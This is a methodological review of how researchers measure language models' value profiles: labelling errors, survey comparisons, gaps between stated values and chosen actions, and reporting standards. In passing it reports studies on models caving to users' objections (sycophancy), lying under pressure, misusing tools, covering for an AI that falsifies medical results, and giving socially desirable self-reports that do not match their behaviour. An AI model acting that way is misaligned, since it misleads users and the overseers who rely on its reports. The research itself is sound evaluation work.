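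The older formula's one advantage is that researchers can reuse its error rates on another chatbot's replies without new human labels. This works only if the labeller makes errors at the same rates on both chatbots' replies. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a model to judge whether items from different peer reviews were similar, and used 164 pairs with known answers to correct the model's results on 65,704 pairs. None of the 164 came from two human reviewers, so applying the correction to such pairs relied on what the researchers call a "plausible but untested assumption". Using error rates from English replies to correct labels on Hindi ones would require the same assumption, and a comparison between languages needs to establish whether the rates are equal.

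"True share" in these formulas also means only the share the reference labellers would report. The two readers of the Russian texts often disagreed, so another pair might have produced different reference labels and a different correction.

### What 106 models answered in a survey

Another way to test a value profile is to compare it with a measure that doesn't depend on value labels, most commonly a questionnaire. The largest such study, *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models. The queries drew on the World Values Survey, an international survey of public attitudes. The researchers converted the models' answers, and those of about 95,000 people who had taken the survey, into scores on Schwartz's ten values.

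The models' profiles clustered closely, mostly outside the range of the human ones. Most models were further from the nearest country than any two countries were from each other. The researchers conclude that models have their own stable value system, narrower than human diversity.

Of 21 representative models, 11 gave less varied answers than the population of any country did, but part of this narrowness may come from the comparison. It sets differences between people in a country against differences between one model's repeated answers. One person who took the survey many times would probably also vary less than a country. This explains less well why the models' answers are so distant from those of the countries. That distance shows that models answer survey questions unlike any national population, but not that they give advice or act according to those answers.

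### Testing items against people's own values

To compare questionnaire answers with ordinary replies, researchers need to know which values the replies express. In *Value Portrait*, Han, Choi and colleagues (2025) linked responses to values without asking annotators to label them. They collected 104 real questions, some that users had asked chatbots and some that people had asked each other, and had GPT-4o write five responses to each. Then 681 people, about 46 per response, rated how similar the responses were to their own thoughts and completed a short Schwartz questionnaire. If people who value security highly tend to identify with a response, it becomes a test item for security.

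Han and colleagues also tried this on texts from two existing labelled datasets. People's own values matched the original label for only 5% of the ValueNet texts and 10% of the FULCRA texts. The researchers suggest that the other labels probably reflect the annotators' biases and stereotypes.

This conclusion goes too far, because the two methods measure different things. Advice to lock the door at night expresses security, but nearly everyone agrees with it, including people who care little about security. Agreeing with it would reveal almost nothing about a person's values, even though the label is right. Still, the low match rates suggest that a text labelled "security" may not be one that security-minded people would endorse.

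Value Portrait tested 520 responses against ten values, which makes 5,200 correlations, and kept those that were statistically significant and stronger than 0.3. With 46 raters, about 220 unrelated pairs would pass this test by chance. Value Portrait kept 549 pairs, so up to two fifths of its links between responses and values could be accidental.

In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) estimated the links from some of the raters and tested them on the rest, who identified more with responses that matched their own values. The items are therefore informative as a group, even if many individual links are wrong.

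Han and colleagues had 44 models rate how similar the responses were to their own thoughts. Most scored high on benevolence, security and self-direction, and low on tradition, power and achievement. These ratings are still self-reports, so Song and colleagues instead calculated how likely each of eight open models was to write each of the same responses, and ranked the ten values accordingly.

The resulting rankings correlated at about 0.3 with the same models' questionnaire rankings, compared with 0.74 between two versions of the questionnaire. All eight models scored higher on power and lower on hedonism than they did on the longer questionnaire.

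One likely reason is that questionnaire items make it obvious what they measure. When Song and colleagues asked models whether an item measured a given value, the average F1 score was about 0.7 for questionnaire items and 0.09 for Value Portrait items. A model can therefore recognise a question about benevolence and give the socially desirable answer. The comparison is limited, though, because people's ratings determined which value each response stands for. A model may be likely to give a response that appeals to people who value power, but for some unrelated reason.

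### Stated values and chosen actions

*Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) compares what models say they value with what they choose. Ten models took a Schwartz questionnaire and then chose actions in situations from 3,000 Reddit posts. Two language models had written an action for each of the ten values, and each question offered four of these actions. On average, a model's questionnaire profile correlated with its choices at 0.32. The figure was 0.41 for 47 people who did the same tasks, so weak agreement between the two measures is not unique to models.

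Every pair of models made choices that correlated at 0.99 or higher. The researchers take this as evidence that the models' values have converged. But the average human profile also correlated with the models' at 0.99, which suggests that the profiles may simply measure which values lead to sensible advice on Reddit problems. For someone asking about debt, for example, the security option is usually better advice than the hedonism option. Researchers could test this explanation by having people rate the options as advice and then comparing only options of similar quality.

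*Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025) used 14,784 actions across cultures and social topics and found that six models' stated values matched their actions poorly. The size of the mismatch varied by value, culture and topic.

*Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (Chiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied dilemmas that an AI system might face, such as whether to report another AI that is falsifying promising medical results. Claude 3.5 Sonnet named the values behind each option and sorted them into 16 categories. A value rose in a model's ranking when the model chose options which that value supported. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both ranked privacy 14th of 16 when asked directly, but it came first in the rankings based on their choices.

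The correlation between the models' stated value rankings and the rankings based on their choices was −0.12 for GPT-4o and −0.32 for Claude. With only 16 values, neither figure is clearly different from zero, so the models did not necessarily choose against their stated values, but the results rule out close agreement. The results also depend on Claude's labels for the options. People rated how well these labels fit, but did not first choose labels of their own.

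### Which measure predicts behaviour on new tasks

A value profile would be most useful if it predicted how a model behaves in untested situations. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) compared ways of making such predictions on nine behavioural evaluations, covering areas such as discrimination, lying under pressure and misuse of tools. The task was to predict the situations in which a given model would show a behaviour more often, such as the school subjects in which it would more often abandon a correct answer when a user objected.

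| Basis for the prediction | Average correlation with behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model's description of what it would do | 0.04 |
| The model's choice between conflicting values | 0.09 |
| The model's behaviour in newly written, similar scenarios | 0.14 |
| The model's prediction after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The same prediction about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

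None of these methods counts value labels in replies, so the study doesn't test label-based profiles directly. But the third row shows that a model's actual behaviour in similar scenarios predicts little, so a profile from one set of requests may not carry over to another, even with perfect labels. The last row shows that much behaviour depends on the situation and is common to many models. An average of other models can therefore help to identify risky situations, but it cannot show what is distinctive about the model being evaluated.

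Self-reports predict behaviour better when the questions are specific. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, asked 11 models about their intentions for a particular task, such as a card game involving risk. When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, answers correlated with behaviour at 0.40 across three tasks, while broad personality questions predicted almost nothing. When they were in separate conversations, the correlation disappeared for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Conversations with a deployed chatbot don't include a questionnaire, so the test with separate conversations is more relevant.

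Chiu and colleagues have the most direct evidence on label-based profiles. They compared 28 models' value rankings with their scores on HarmBench, which tests whether models resist harmful requests and did not overlap with the dilemmas. Models that gave more weight to privacy tended to be safer (correlation 0.51), as did those that favoured truthfulness (0.43). Models that favoured care tended to be less safe (−0.48). The correlations are moderate, and many of the models come from the same developers. A company's safety training could make its models both favour privacy and refuse harmful requests. If so, the link might not hold for a company that trains its models differently.

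When a model's questionnaire answers agree with a model labeller, the labels may still be wrong. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, asked models about behaviours typical of chatbots, such as adding unrequested disclaimers. People and model judges then rated the models' open-ended replies. Self-reports correlated with people's ratings at 0.09 on average. For responsiveness, which includes adapting to the user, they correlated with the model judges' ratings at 0.53 but with people's at 0.18. This difference is barely statistically significant. If it is real, models share an idea of responsiveness that people do not see in the replies. A researcher who checked value labels only against questionnaires could mistake that shared idea for evidence that the labels are correct.

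The most dependable way to predict how a model will behave on a task is to measure its behaviour on very similar tasks. Profiles based on choices in dilemmas have some predictive value, while broad questionnaires have very little.

### Which claims survive

The table grades typical claims by whether labelling errors of the size reported so far could plausibly produce them.

| Claim from a value profile | Verdict | Main reason |
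|---|---|---|
| Model A expresses a broad group of values far more than model B, on the same requests, in one language and with one labeller | Usually sound | Error rates would have to differ enormously between the models |
| A new version expresses a value slightly more than the old one | Needs human labels for both versions | A change in style can change recall |
| A model's third most common value is universalism and its fourth is security | Unsound | Small errors reorder close values, and a different labeller can move a value from the top to the bottom |
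| A model expresses a rare value in 0.5% of replies | Unsound | False positives may outnumber correct labels |
| A model expresses a value a few points more in one language than in another | Unsound without error rates for both languages | Unequal recall can create the whole gap |
| A model will act on a value in a new kind of task | Needs a test on that task | Profiles may not carry over |

Researchers can calculate how unequal recall would have to be to produce a given gap. If a labeller finds a value in 40% of one model's replies and 10% of another's, recall would have to be about four times as high on the first model's replies to produce that gap with no real difference between the models. A check of a few hundred replies would probably reveal such unequal recall. The false gap between 5.7% and 9.0% requires recall to be only 1.7 times as high, which is easy to miss.

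Results for broad groups of values are more reliable than results for single values, but labelling errors still affect them. In the Russian study, errors moved one group's share by 4.9 points, so a difference of that size between two models' profiles deserves little weight. Using the same labeller for every model makes a comparison fairer, although the labeller may still be more accurate on one model's style than on another's.

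### What an evaluation should report

Readers can judge a value profile for themselves if the evaluation includes the following:

- **Independent double labelling.** At least two people label a random sample of the replies under evaluation, without seeing the model's labels or each other's. The sample should cover every model and language in the comparison.
- **Agreement for each label.** Each kappa or alpha should come with the number of times each person used the label.
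- **The "none" rate.** This should appear separately for each labeller, model and language, because it depends on both the labeller's strictness and the catalogue's coverage.
- **Confusion tables.** These show which values the labeller mixes up and in which direction. For labellers that can apply several values to a reply, researchers can report recall and the false positive rate for each value. Either way, readers can then correct the published shares.
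- **A second labeller.** A model from another company should label at least part of the material, and the evaluation should state which findings hold under both labellers.
- **Results under a second catalogue.** In *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models*, models that scored high on Schwartz's security tended to score low on a model-derived factor called risk-taking (correlation −0.78). A finding that one model is more cautious than another should therefore appear under both catalogues. If it appears under only one, it may depend on how that catalogue divides up values.

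A random sample contains few examples of rare values. For a value in 2% of replies, researchers would need to label about 2,500 replies to find 50 examples. They can reduce the work by sampling more heavily from replies the labelling model tagged with the value, then weighting the results to match the full set. They also need to sample replies the model did not tag with the value, because any examples it missed will be among them.
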